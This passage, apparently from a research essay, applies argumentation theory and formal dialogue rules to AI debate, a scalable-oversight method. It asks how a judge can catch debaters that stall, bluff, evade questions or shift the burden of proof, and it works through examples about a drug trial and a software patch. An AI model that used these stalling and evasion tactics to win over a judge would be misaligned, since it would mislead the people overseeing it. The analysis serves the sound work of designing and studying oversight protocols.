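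Calling the husband's question an illicit shift seems a little harsh. Krabbe and van Laar note that negotiators usually give reasons for their offers, so he may only be asking for hers, perhaps because he cooked all last week. To judge him, we have to know what he is trying to do, and we can't tell that from the two lines of dialogue.

What the answerer has already said can matter as much as the type of dialogue. "Have you stopped cheating on your income taxes?" is a reasonable question in a legal cross-examination if the witness has already admitted to cheating. It is a trick if the person has admitted nothing, because answering either yes or no concedes that they cheated.

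Walton and Macagno also quote Aristotle comparing argument to a shared piece of business and calling anyone who hinders it a bad partner. He applies this to people who ask contentious questions and to answerers who won't grant the obvious or see the point of a question. The dishonest debater in the exchange about varying density arguably did both in one turn.

### Where AI debate belongs

Two debaters who defend different answers are in the starting situation of a persuasion dialogue, but they have little reason to persuade each other. Walton defines rational persuasion roughly as using a valid argument to derive a claim that the listener didn't already accept from premises that the listener does accept. In AI debate, the listener is the judge, so a debater needs premises that the judge accepts, even if the opponent rejects them.

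Walton and Macagno class debate as a mixture of persuasion and eristic dialogue, in which two parties disagree in front of a third and try to influence it as well as each other. An audience may matter even when nobody planned a debate. Krabbe observes that a conversation shifts towards debate when bystanders from outside the group begin to influence it.

The eristic part of AI debate serves fewer purposes than a human quarrel. Quarrels let people vent their anger and sometimes leave them understanding each other better, but two AI debaters have no relationship to repair. The only purpose left is winning in the eyes of onlookers, which is what the training reward reinforces.

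The shared goal is different, because developers hold debates to find out which answer is right, as in an inquiry, or at least to settle a disagreement on its merits, as in a persuasion dialogue. AI debate therefore combines the goal of persuasion or inquiry with an eristic reward. Calling the goal "shared" is also a bit misleading, since it belongs to the developers and the judge, and a trained debater may not have it. The original hope for debate was that this wouldn't matter, because honest argument would be the best way to win.

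Dialogue between the judge and a debater is simpler. A judge who asks what a term means is in an information-seeking dialogue, because the judge knows less and isn't competing. A judge who suspects a bluff is carrying out the kind of examination Aristotle described, and can notice that an answer contradicts an earlier one without understanding the subject. But a contradiction doesn't prove that the debater is bluffing, because a genuine expert can also slip up under questioning. In the 2018 version of debate the judge only reads, so the debaters have to examine each other for the judge.

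When a debater cross-examines a copy of its opponent, it can often predict the copy's answers, so it would be odd to call this information-seeking, except in the sense that the judge gets the information. Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon's model of examination dialogues fits much better. In the iceberg debate, for example, the honest side could ask a copy of its opponent from early in the debate which sense of "displacement" it meant, then show the answer next to a later step that needs the other sense. The honest side would be setting a trap with a question whose answer it already knew, but neither of these counts against it in an examination.

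### A test for disguised questions

Walton and Krabbe weren't writing about AI debate, but their theory suggests a test that a judge might apply to it. Flag a question if all of the following hold:

1. Its wording presents it as a request for information.
2. In the debate, it works as an attack or a delay.
3. The shift is illicit, because it doesn't help the judge settle the main issue and neither the rules nor the opponent agreed to it.

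The wording matters because an open attack, such as "How can you defend line four, which divides by zero?", is plainly an objection, and the judge can treat it as one. The last condition exempts questions like the homeowner's, which change the type of dialogue for a good reason.

In an invented debate about a medical trial, the proposer writes that the trial showed that a drug reduced relapses by 30%. The critic asks, "What do you count as a relapse?", and the proposer answers that a relapse is a return to hospital within a year.

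An honest critic who has read the trial knows that the 30% figure was for any return of symptoms and that returns to hospital fell by only 4%. It says so on its next turn. Its request for clarification has now worked as an attack, so the first two conditions hold. But the judge has learned that the proposer's claim is wrong, so the third condition fails and the critic is not flagged.

Now suppose the proposer is right and returns to hospital did fall by 30%. A stalling critic asks the same question and gets the same answer. It then asks whether a single night in hospital counts, then whether the year runs from the first dose or the last. The figure is 30% whichever way the proposer answers. The proposer uses its remaining space on definitions and never explains why the patients who dropped out of the trial don't affect the result. The judge rejects the answer for that reason. All three conditions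 hold, so the test flags the later questions, and perhaps the first.

The test gives the right result in both cases, but only because we know what the trial found. The first two conditions, which come from the types of dialogue, hold for both the honest critic and the staller, so only the third distinguishes them. Applying it requires knowing whether the choice between definitions changes the figure, and in an AI debate the debaters often know this when the judge doesn't.

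A judge might instead check whether the questioner uses the answer. The honest critic did, by comparing it with the trial. But a staller can easily build on an answer too, for example by writing "So you mean returns to hospital. Would a single night count?" Honest critics also sometimes ask a fair question, get a good reply and have nothing to add. In ordinary conversation they would admit that the reply was good. A critic trained to win rarely does, so even an honest one would probably just change the subject, as a staller does.

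### Objections and replies

Real conversations mix types of dialogue, often within a few lines. Walton describes a group of academics deliberating about where to go for dinner. When one says that a restaurant is too far away and another disagrees, they start a persuasion dialogue about distance. If somebody asks how long the journey takes, they may be seeking information. Walton accepts that people often disagree about whether a given argument belongs to persuasion or deliberation. Krabbe and van Laar go further and say that several models can apply to one conversation, and that an analyst chooses among them mainly according to the interests of the research. That is fine for scholars, but it's a serious problem if the label decides who wins a debate, since two judges could label the same question differently without either making a mistake.

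Defenders can reply that a debate's rules could settle in advance which type of dialogue the debaters are in. In Walton's model, every dialogue has an opening stage, in which the parties agree on its type and goal, followed by an argumentation stage and a closing stage. Developers could likewise set the type and goal of each phase of a debate, for instance by reserving one phase for clarification and treating any objection made there as out of turn. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would also let a staller ask for one definition after another during the clarification phase, since the rules call for such requests there.

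The theory of shifts applies to moves as well as aims, and a question is illicit only if it gets in the way of the dialogue's shared goal. This is the natural reply to another objection, that finding an eristic aim can't tell us which side is stalling because both debaters have one. Two people in a persuasion dialogue also want opposite things, and nobody thinks they are cheating.

This reply seems right, but it leaves dialogue types with only a small role in detecting bad faith. Asking whether a question gets in the way of the goal is very close to asking whether it is in bad faith in the functional sense, and somebody who could answer that wouldn't need to identify the type of dialogue first. The types still help to explain *why* the question is unfair and what sort of reply would have been appropriate.

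The hardest objection to answer is that honest debaters also shift between types of dialogue, and often conceal it. Socrates is the obvious example. Walton and Macagno class Socratic dialogue as mixed because it starts from an open problem and then includes stretches in which Socrates refutes whatever the other person has said. Krabbe even finds some eristic quibbling in these conversations, although their apparent purpose is to get at the truth. Socrates typically asks for a definition as though he wants to learn it, then refutes the answer within a few questions.

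Honest debaters also have good reason to hide the purpose of their questions. If the critic in the medical debate had announced that it would use the definition of "relapse" to attack the 30% figure, a dishonest proposer would have kept the definition vague. (A proposer that is a copy of the critic might see the attack coming anyway.) The honest critic hid its purpose as thoroughly as the staller did, so if concealment were enough to make a shift illicit, a judge would have to penalise one of the best methods for exposing a false claim.

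Walton and Macagno accept that types of dialogue alone can't determine which shifts are licit. They propose also looking at what the parties already take for granted and at the moves before and after the question. For this they use a profile of dialogue, a short map of the moves that should come before a given move and the moves that may follow it. Macagno and Toniolo (2022) explain in *Introduction to the Special Issue* that a reply or a refusal to reply normally follows a question, but a proposal or an unrelated statement does not. In *Profiles of Dialogue for Repairing Faults in Arguments from Expert Opinion*, Koszowy and Walton (2017) apply the method to a software engineer's legal deposition to identify a fallacy in which somebody appeals to an expert's opinion in a way that prevents further questions.

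Profiles are probably the most useful tool this part of argumentation theory offers an AI judge. The profile for the tax question includes an earlier question, whether the person ever cheated. If nobody has asked it, the later question is loaded, and a judge can see this without knowing anything about the person's taxes. The same check works when a critic asks why the proposer dropped a minus sign, since the judge can look back to see whether anyone established that there was one. It also works on answerers, because a debater who responds to a yes-or-no question with an unrelated claim has departed from the profile.

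Profiles help less with requests for clarification. Asking what a word means is a normal next move after almost any statement, and each of the staller's questions about relapses follows properly from the answer before it. The problem is that the staller asks more questions than there is space to answer, which a profile of only two or three moves doesn't show.

### Whether the types can be measured

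Most of this theory rests on examples that theorists chose or made up. A few communication researchers have tried to find out whether the types correspond to anything measurable. Cionea, Hample and Fink (2013), in *Dialogue types*, developed self-report scales for persuasion, negotiation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue, and tested whether each scale was reliable and whether it measured one thing or several.

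The early work concerned couples. Cionea's (2012) dissertation, *A Dual Perspective on the Management of Relational Transgressions in Romantic Relationships*, reports experiments with 437 students who were dating and 276 older married adults. Participants read about a hypothetical case in which one partner wronged the other, and were asked, among other things, which type of dialogue they would lean towards. Only negotiation left people satisfied with how the couple handled the problem.

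*Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) extends the scales to inquiry and deliberation, and adds "information giving" as a seventh type. Participants rated statements about how they argue from 0 to 100. An information-seeking item reads "I try to find out more information from the other person", while the eristic items include "I try to vent". The first of its two studies recruited people through Mechanical Turk and found that the scales were reliable, after the researchers dropped two items. (The text gives the number of participants as 189, but a note to the results gives 305.)

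In the second study, 286 undergraduates filled in the scales. Persuasion scored highest, with a mean of about 82, and eristic dialogue scored lowest. Eristic scores were essentially uncorrelated with the others, except for deliberation. This is mildly encouraging for detection, because it suggests that the wish to fight is separate from the wish to persuade or to learn.

Earlier work by the same group, however, found that persuasion, negotiation and information-seeking were so highly correlated that the researchers wondered whether people can tell them apart in everyday arguments. A judge has to distinguish persuasion from information-seeking to decide whether a critic is building a case against the proposer or asking for information. In the student study, persuasion was less strongly linked to information-seeking than the other constructive types were, so the overlap may depend on the setting.

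In a published commentary on the original scales paper, Walton (2013) strongly supported the project and said that argumentation theory badly needed such tests if it was to become more than a collection of abstract theories. He admitted that he didn't entirely understand the method. He was surprised that people didn't seem to use deliberation, since couples constantly have to decide what to do together. He suspected that this was due to the focus on wrongdoing, because a perceived wrong invites persuasion or negotiation first. Later results fit this guess, as students who answered about their arguments in general rated deliberation about as highly as negotiation.

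Walton's other complaint, which matters more for AI debate, is that the scales have no separate category for explanation but include it under persuasion. One persuasion item is about how much people would try to explain their position, and the next is about how much they would try to give reasons for it. Walton regards the first as a request for an explanation and the second as a request for an argument. Clarification requests in a debate are often requests for explanation, so the scales blur a distinction that a judge would need to tell whether the proposer has answered.

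A more basic problem is that the scales record what people say about their own habits, and the order of preference in the student study roughly matches what people in Western cultures would consider respectable. Few people who stall on purpose would say so in a questionnaire. One of the eristic items, "I try to take the opposite position from the other person", would also be true of any debater with an assigned side, even an honest one.

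The best evidence that people can identify dialogue types in a transcript comes from medicine. Walton reports a study in which Lamiani and colleagues applied a formal model of deliberation to 30 real consultations between doctors and patients with haemophilia, a rare bleeding disorder. They found at least one deliberation in 80% of the consultations, and could identify where an opening or closing stage was missing. One patient refused treatment for hepatitis, explained that he had always been against taking drugs, and eventually agreed to try it. The doctor asked "Why?" when he first refused, and used his answers to argue for the treatment. This shift from asking to persuading was easy to follow, but neither of them was trying to disguise what they were doing.

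## Rules for which questions may be asked

A judge would have had to track the whole exchange to catch the critic who kept asking for definitions of "relapse". Formal dialogue systems offer a way to track an exchange this way. Each is a set of rules for which moves a player may make at each point and how each move changes a public record of the players' commitments.

Medieval logicians studied such systems, and the philosopher Charles Hamblin revived them in 1970. They are attractive for AI debate because a program can apply many of the rules without knowing whether what the players say is true.

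### Moves, replies and commitment stores

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the systems that philosophers and computer scientists had built for persuasion and lists six common moves. In the table, φ is any statement and S is a set of reasons. A player's commitment store is the running public list of their commitments.

| Move | Meaning | Typical replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
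|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | φ is true | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ | adds φ |
| why φ | Give me a reason for φ | φ since S; retract φ | none |
| φ since S | Here are my reasons for φ | why, or concede, for any reason in S | adds the reasons |
| concede φ | I accept φ | none | adds φ |
| retract φ | I'm not committed to φ | none | removes φ |
| question φ | Do you think φ is true? | claim φ; claim not-φ; retract φ | none |

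The last column shows why questions carry so little risk. Someone who never said φ can also use "retract" to put on record that they aren't committed to φ.

None of the six moves is a request to explain a word. "What do you mean by the density varying?" doesn't challenge a statement, and nobody can answer it with yes or no. Some later systems add such a request. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes a game for medical experts with three kinds of request. Players ask for an explanation if they know that a statement is true but not why, for a justification if they disagree with it, and for a clarification if they don't understand a term in it. Each request has its own kind of reply, so the answerer knows what would count as an answer. But which request is appropriate depends on what the questioner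 knows or believes. That works for doctors trying to agree on a diagnosis, but a questioner who wants to stall can pick whichever request takes longest to answer.

### How the systems differ

*Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) describes Hamblin's own example, which Hamblin called a Why-Because System with Questions. Two players, White and Black, take turns. They can assert or withdraw statements, ask yes-or-no questions, ask "Why A?", or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. A player asked "Why A?" may only assert A again, say "No commitment A", or give a reason B together with the statement that if B is true, so is A.

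Hamblin also considered a stricter, optional rule under which a player may ask "Why A?" only if the other player is committed to A and the questioner isn't. Walton thinks this would make the first two replies unnecessary, since the answerer must already be committed to A. That seems only half right, because a player who has asserted A may still want to withdraw it when challenged.

In Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system, silence implies consent. According to Prakken, a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it. Mackenzie also limits challenges. If a player challenges something that follows in a single step from their own commitments, the other player can demand that they either accept it or give up one of the commitments that imply it. Someone committed to *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" can face this demand over *q* but not over *r*, because people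 can't be expected to see every consequence of what they say.

In 1995 Walton and Krabbe, who also drew up the list of dialogue types, published two systems of dialogue rules, one permissive and one rigorous. The rigorous system is for discussing what follows logically from the players' commitments. The permissive one is for arguing about a topic of substance, so it is closer to AI debate. Its players must defend their assertions but not their concessions. On each turn, a player must concede or challenge every premise of the arguments the other side has just made, including unstated ones. Players can't challenge their own commitments, and they can't ask whether φ is true if the other player is already committed to φ. The dialogue ends after a fixed number of turns.

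### A debate about a software patch

Suppose that an online shop's software sometimes loses orders, and the proposer claims that a patch fixes the bug. The patch relies on a lock, a device that makes different parts of a program take turns. The debate involves six statements:

- **F:** The patch fixes the bug.
- **T:** Orders vanish only when the software saves two at once.
- **S:** With the patch, the software never saves two at once.
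- **L:** Every save has to take the lock first.
- **H:** Only one save can hold the lock at a time.
- **N:** The nightly import saves orders without taking the lock.

Here the patch is faulty because N is true. The critic tries to narrow the argument down to the flaw. At move 8, it demands that the other side resolve a contradiction, a kind of demand that Hamblin, Mackenzie, and Walton and Krabbe all allow.

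| Move | Proposer's store | Critic's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposer: claim F | F | empty |
| 2. Critic: why F? | F | empty |
| 3. Proposer: F since T and S | F, T, S | empty |
| 4. Critic: concede T; why S? | F, T, S | T |
| 5. Proposer: S since L and H | F, T, S, L, H | T |
| 6. Critic: concede H; question N | F, T, S, L, H | T, H |
| 7. Proposer: claim N | F, T, S, L, H, N | T, H |
| 8. Critic: resolve L and N | F, T, S, L, H, N | T, H |
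| 9. Proposer: retract L | F, T, S, H, N | T, H |
| 10. Critic: why S? | F, T, S, H, N | T, H |
| 11. Proposer: retract S and F | T, H, N | T, H |

The judge can follow this without understanding locks, because "every save takes the lock" and "the import saves without it" can't both be true, and both are in the proposer's commitment store. The critic's concessions also help the judge see which parts of the argument are not in dispute.

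The proposer could have lied at move 7 by denying N. Its store would then have been consistent, and the critic would have had to show the judge the code. The rules require players to be consistent, which is much easier to check than whether their statements are true.

Now suppose that the patch works and the import takes the lock like everything else. The critic stalls, and the proposer needs four more statements:

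- **R:** In the logs, every lost order overlapped with another save.
- **G:** The logs are complete.
- **W:** The software logs each save as it happens.
- **D:** Nobody has deleted any entries.

| Move | Proposer's store | Critic's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. As before | F, T, S | empty |
| 4. Critic: why T? | F, T, S | empty |
| 5. Proposer: T since R and G | F, T, S, R, G | empty |
| 6. Critic: why G? | F, T, S, R, G | empty |
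| 7. Proposer: G since W and D | F, T, S, R, G, W, D | empty |
| 8. Critic: why D? | F, T, S, R, G, W, D | empty |

The proposer then runs out of space. It has defended the logs at length but never explained how the lock works, so the judge rejects a correct answer. A careful engineer might have asked all of these questions, since incomplete logs would be a real problem.

The stores do differ, since the honest critic conceded two statements and the staller conceded none, but an empty store is at best a reason for the judge to look more closely. A staller can easily avoid one by conceding something trivial in each turn, and treating it as a warning sign would be unfair to an honest critic whose opponent offers only doubtful premises.

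### What the rules exclude

The rules are more useful against some cruder tricks. Suppose the proposer in the patch debate has said that every save takes the lock, and the critic then asks whether every save does. Walton and Krabbe's permissive system forbids this question because the proposer is already committed to that claim. Some systems also forbid repeating a challenge. In one family of systems, developed by researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, the dialogue ends when a player repeats a move.

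The critic can't challenge what it has conceded either. In the first debate it accepted that orders vanish only when the software saves two at once. Before it can ask why that is true, it must retract the concession, and the judge can see that it has changed its position. Mackenzie's rule also covers a critic who never conceded a statement outright but accepted others that immediately imply it.

The critic might also ask, "Why does the patch slow the software down?" when the proposer never said that it did. Hamblin's optional rule excludes this question because it lets a player challenge only what the other player is committed to. Without that rule, the proposer can still reply "No commitment". Mackenzie's system handles the question less well because, as Prakken describes it, a challenge commits the *hearer* to the challenged statement. The claim about the slowdown then stays in the proposer's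 commitment store until the proposer withdraws it.

Loaded yes-or-no questions are a little harder to exclude. "Have you fixed the slowdown that the patch causes?" looks like an ordinary question. Prakken's table has no separate rule for presuppositions, although it lets the proposer decline to commit itself either way. To exclude the question, someone must first notice its assumption that the patch causes a slowdown. A language model could probably do that and then check whether the proposer's commitment store contains that statement, much as a judge would look back for an earlier admission in the tax example.

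The rules also apply to evasive answerers. In the ice debate of 2019, the honest side asked a yes-or-no question and got two questions in reply. Prakken's table allows only yes, no or no commitment as a reply, and the permissive system doesn't let players postpone their replies. Either rule would have stopped this evasion, but it would also have stopped an honest debater who needed to know what "varying density" meant. Other systems are less strict. The rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2009) let a player postpone a defence for as long as there are attacks left to make, so a player may answer a question with a question.

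### The endless "why"

None of these rules stops the staller in the patch debate, because it never repeats a question, presupposes anything or challenges its own commitments. Prakken gives the simplest example, in which White claims *p*, Black asks why, White says "*p* since *q*", Black asks why *q*, and so on. He calls this filibustering and points out that players in his own system can avoid losing just by continuing to challenge premises.

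The number of available challenges grows very fast. Suppose that every reason has two premises and no premise ever appears twice. The original claim is at depth 0, its two premises are at depth 1, and their four premises are at depth 2. At depth *k* there are 2^*k* premises, and the questioner can challenge each of them once without breaking a rule. The total down to that depth is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 1.

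At depth 10 there are 1,024 new challenges, or 2,047 counting those at shallower depths. Answering them all would add 4,094 statements to the proposer's commitment store and none to the critic's.

The permissive system makes this worse because a player who gives an incomplete argument, as everyday arguments usually are, is also committed to the unstated link, "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The critic can challenge that link too, so a reason with two premises offers three targets, and the count at depth 10 rises to 3^10, or 59,049. Because players must deal with every premise on each turn, a critic who concedes nothing issues three times as many challenges as on the previous turn. A fixed number of turns limits how long this goes on, but the last few turns could still be enormous.

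A critic who knows where the flaw is doesn't need most of these challenges. It needs one for the claim and one for each level below it, so it reaches a flaw at depth 10 with 11 challenges instead of 2,047. A judge can't always recognise a staller by the number of branches it explores, because a staller can follow a single branch too. The staller in the patch debate asked about the patch, the timing, the logs and the deleted entries, one challenge per level. An honest critic narrows an argument down the same way, and the only difference was that this branch had no flaw at the bottom.

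One remedy is to agree on some facts in advance. Prakken calls these facts the context, and the players must accept them throughout the dialogue. If the shop's logs were part of the context, the questions about deleted entries would be out of order. Prakken notes that, in general, one can prove that a dialogue will end only if the players must take their premises from the context or from the beliefs they started with. A context works well when there is a document that everybody trusts, but poorly when the document may be wrong, because an honest critic can't question it either.

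Hamblin considered another restriction that would have a similar effect, though he thought it stronger than necessary: an answerer may give as reasons only statements that both players already accept. Combined with his rule against challenging one's own commitments, this would end every chain of "whys" after one step. But the critic could then block any argument by accepting nothing. The proposer also couldn't introduce a fact that the critic hadn't accepted, which would largely defeat the purpose of a debate between systems that know more than the judge. (Prakken mentions a third remedy, in which a referee makes the challenger argue for its doubt. That changes who has to prove what.)

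### Limits on repetition

Dialogical logic, which the German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed from the late 1950s, treats logical proof as a game in which a proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. If the proponent says "A and B", the opponent asks for one half, and the proponent must state it. A player who has no move left loses, so an opponent who could keep asking for the same half would never lose.

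Lorenz originally prevented this with numerical limits. Some later versions instead banned delaying tactics by allowing only moves that changed the situation. This is closer to what we want from a debate, but somebody has to decide what counts as a change. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) returns to numerical limits, called repetition ranks. After the proponent states the thesis, the opponent and then the proponent each choose a whole number as their rank. A player with rank 2 may challenge the same statement at most twice. Answers can be limited too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives the example of a rule that a player can't repeat a defence against the same attack.

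Repetition ranks guarantee that every game ends, and a referee can enforce them just by counting. A high rank gives the questioner little advantage because, as the Stanford entry explains, a player who can answer a challenge once can answer it again.

The method works in logic because challenges usually break a statement into smaller pieces. "A and B" becomes A, and a statement with no logical parts can't be broken up further. Repeating the same challenge is then the main way to keep a game going. But in an ordinary argument, each "why" brings in new statements that may be longer than the old one. A limit of one challenge per statement would still permit all 2,047 challenges in the example above, because each concerns a different statement. The rule against delaying tactics fails for the same reason, at least on a literal reading, since each answer adds two new commitments to the proposer's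 store and so changes the situation.

A limit on the *total* number of challenges would stop the staller but also limit how deep an honest critic can go. With *m* challenges, a critic who knows where the flaw is can reach depth *m* − 1. Five challenges reach depth 4, so a dishonest proposer who knows the limit will try to keep its false premise at depth 5. A critic who has to search for the flaw is much worse off, since testing every statement down to depth 2 takes seven challenges. Each extra challenge lets the well-informed critic go one level deeper but also lets the staller waste one more answer. The right limit therefore depends on how deep the flaws in a particular kind of argument tend to be, which the designer of a debate usually has to guess.

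Limits on repetition can also block legitimate questions, even though they do little against a clever staller. At move 10 of the first patch debate, the critic asked "Why S?" for the second time, with good reason, because the proposer had just withdrawn half of its earlier answer. A simple ban on repeated questions would have protected the proposer from having to admit that the patch didn't work. This particular problem is easy to fix by allowing a repeat whenever the earlier answer is no longer in the answerer's store.

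The rule against repeating questions is harder to fix for cases where the earlier answers were inadequate. Wells and Snaith (2022), in *Reconsidering RepStat Rules in Dialectical Games*, give the example of a 1997 BBC interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former minister Michael Howard "Did you threaten to overrule him?" at least twelve times. They suggest that the repetition showed the lack of an answer more clearly than saying "that doesn't answer the question" would have. In dialogical logic, a second challenge is nearly pointless because the rules define exactly what counts as a reply. Howard's replies, however, looked like answers but didn't answer the question, and a rule that let Paxman ask only once would have allowed Howard to escape with a single evasion.

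A ban on repeating moves can end a discussion too soon, even if it looks reasonable. Prakken tests the Toulouse-Liverpool rules on a conversation in which Paul says his car is safe and Olga disagrees. In the original version, Olga first mentions newspaper reports of faulty airbags, then the car's high top speed, and Paul gives in. Under these stricter rules, the dialogue ends before Olga can mention the speed, because neither speaker can continue without repeating a move.

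Wells and Snaith also describe health coaches who restate what a patient has agreed to, partly to check that both understand it the same way. Their solution is to run a strict game and a permissive one at the same time, with machines choosing their moves mainly from the strict game and people free to use either. This makes sense when a machine is talking to a patient, but in AI debate both debaters are machines arguing in front of a judge who may lose track of the argument. An honest debater therefore has much the same reasons to repeat itself as the health coaches do.

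### Paraphrase

A ban on repetition also seems easy to evade. A critic who has asked "Does every save take the lock?" can then ask "Is there any save that skips the lock?" A program that compares the words will treat these as different questions, although answering one also answers the other.

This objection was more serious before language models. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran Prakken's rules using a language model to judge whether two commitments meant the same thing. A model could also judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It would make some mistakes, but a plain rewording is not hard to recognize.

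Questions that overlap without being equivalent are harder to handle. Once the proposer has said that every save takes the lock, it has implicitly answered "Does the nightly import take the lock?" A ban on questions whose answers are implied by earlier ones would exclude this question, but in the first patch debate it exposed the flaw. General claims often fail because of a particular exception, and critics find these exceptions by asking about particular cases.

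If the ban covers only exact equivalents, however, a staller can ask about the nightly import, then the morning import, then refunds, then gift cards. Mackenzie's single-step test doesn't distinguish the staller from a good-faith critic, because each of these cases is only one step from "every save". The difference is that a good-faith critic has some reason to expect an exception. A rule could require critics to state that reason, but someone would then have to judge whether it was good.

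### Relevance

The patch debate would have gone better if the staller had been limited to relevant questions. Prakken's system shows that a program can, to some extent, compute relevance from a list of moves. This partly answers the objection to formal rules that relevance needs judgement.

In that system, every move after the first either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out", so a move with no attacks on it is in. Otherwise it is out. The proponent is currently winning if the opening claim is in. A new move is relevant only if changing its target to out would make the speaker the current winner. A program can determine all this from the record. It would reject a question about the colour of the shop's website, or a challenge to a side argument that no longer affects who is winning.

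The staller's questions pass this test. Once the proposer has supported T with the logs, it has answered every challenge and is winning. "Why are the logs complete?" removes that support, so the earlier challenge to T stands again, the argument for the patch fails, and the critic is winning until the proposer replies. The question is therefore relevant in Prakken's sense, as are the next one about deleted entries and any other new challenge to a premise that currently supports the claim. The test shows that the claim depends on a premise, but it doesn't show whether there is serious reason to doubt that premise, and the staller's questions waste time because they lack such a reason.

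The test also excludes some excellent questions. Prakken gives a short cross-examination in which a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day was during the summer holiday, and he says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks, "Aren't all students away during summer holiday?" Neither of the first two questions attacks anything the witness has said, so a system that requires every move to attack or surrender excludes them. Mackenzie's and Walton and Krabbe's systems allow them by including Hamblin's kind of yes-or-no question, but they also let players ask about nearly anything. Walton and Krabbe accept that relevance in their permissive system depends partly on how cooperative the players are, so the system gives little assurance of relevance when both players are training to win.

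In one of Wells and Snaith's examples, a health coach asks a similar question. The patient has looked up diets on Google and doesn't believe the professionals. The coach asks what the patient searches through when she researches a piece for work. The question isn't about food, but it gets her to consider whether she could do her own job with Google alone.

A judge could allow such questions for a while to see where they lead. The prosecutor needed only three questions. But a critic with nothing to reveal can also say that the point is coming, and the proposer may run out of space before the judge stops believing this.

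## Who has to prove what, and when a question changes it

The staller in the patch debate asked relevant questions but had no reason to think the logs were incomplete. Whether a critic must give such a reason, or may just ask and wait for an answer, depends on who has the burden of proof.

Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, requires anyone who advances a standpoint to defend it if asked. In AI debate, the burden of proof therefore falls first on the proposer, who has offered an answer. A critic who only doubts that answer has not yet advanced a standpoint to defend.

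### Evading, reversing and raising the burden

A party evades the burden of proof by making a claim and then refusing to defend it. The proposer in the patch debate might write that any competent engineer can see the patch works, so that anyone who asks for a reason looks incompetent.

A party reverses the burden of proof when it makes a claim and requires the other side to disprove it. The proposer does this if it tells a critic who has only expressed doubt to show that the patch fails. A critic might also do it by claiming that the patch slows the shop down and inviting the proposer to prove otherwise.

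A party can also raise the standard of proof after hearing the answer. Suppose the proposer explains the lock and answers every objection, and the other party then says none of this counts because nobody has verified the software mathematically. The debate was about whether the patch fixes a bug, and the shop would never have asked for that kind of proof.

It isn't always obvious whether a question is an abuse. In *The burden of criticism*, van Laar and Krabbe (2011) discuss a conversation in which Bruce says that nothing in a test tube is alive, because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks if he is sure, and Bruce asks why she doubts the investigation. Van Laar and Krabbe think a question like his is usually a good one, even though he seems to be dodging. He still has to support his claim, and her answer may show him which point they need to settle.

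A proposer may ask a critic to prove the opposite view only if the critic has asserted it. Krabbe and van Laar distinguish doubting a view from holding the opposite view. A critic who says "I'm not convinced that the patch works" leaves the whole burden of proof with the proposer, but one who says "The patch doesn't work" must defend that claim if asked. Trained critics tend to make the second kind of statement because it sounds stronger, so they often take on a burden of proof too.

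### When a bare question is enough

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a computer model that assigns the burden of proof separately for each premise of an argument. The model uses common patterns of reasoning, each with its own critical questions, which are standard questions for testing arguments of that kind. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, the reasoning is that a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. The critical questions include whether the expert is reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether the claim rests on evidence.

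Theorists have disagreed about what happens when somebody asks one of these questions. On one theory, the argument fails until its author answers. On another, the question has no effect until the questioner backs it with some evidence. Gordon and colleagues think each theory is right about some questions, and they distinguish three kinds of premise.

| Kind of premise | Before anyone questions it | After a bare question |
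|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if its author has supported it | No change |
| Assumption | Holds without support | Holds only if its author supports it |
| Exception | Defeats the argument only if there is enough evidence for it | No change |

So a bare question changes the state of the argument only when it targets an assumption.

Suppose the proposer in the patch debate supports its claim that only one save can hold the lock at a time by citing the engineer who maintains the lock software. The critic asks, "What does she base that on?" Gordon and colleagues treat "the assertion is based on evidence" as an assumption, which holds until someone questions it. The critic needs no evidence to ask, and once it does, the argument fails until the proposer produces some evidence, such as the engineer's test results.

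Now suppose the critic asks, "Is she reliable?" In the model, unreliability counts as an exception. Nobody has given evidence of it, so the argument still stands and the proposer can ignore the question. If the critic shows that the engineer vouched for an earlier lock that failed, the exception has some support, and the proposer has to respond.

Gordon and colleagues justify this difference by pointing to who has better access to the evidence. An engineer's bad record is fairly easy to document, but nobody can easily prove that she has never been wrong.

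This is a promising way to deal with the staller. If "somebody deleted log entries" is an exception, the staller's last question has no effect, and the proposer can use its remaining space on the lock. In the earlier example where every reason has two premises, a critic could issue 2,047 challenges down to depth 10. If a bare question could unsettle only one premise in each pair, there would be only 11 such challenges, one per level.

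However, somebody has to decide which premises are exceptions, and Gordon and colleagues call this a policy question that depends on the field. The same fact can often be classified either way. "Every save takes the lock" could be an ordinary premise, which the proposer has to support. Or the proposer could argue that saves normally take the lock and that "some save skips it" is an exception, which the critic has to support. In the version of the debate where the patch was faulty, this choice would decide whether the critic could expose the nightly import by asking a question or would have to find the code itself. A dishonest proposer would want everything classified as an exception. Who has better access to the evidence can't settle the choice either when the debaters are copies of one model with the same files.

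### Standards of proof

The model also needs a standard for how much support is enough. The weakest standard requires a statement to have one supporting argument whose premises all hold. A stricter one requires a supporting argument that outweighs every opposing argument. The strictest standard that Gordon and colleagues define requires that no opposing argument holds.

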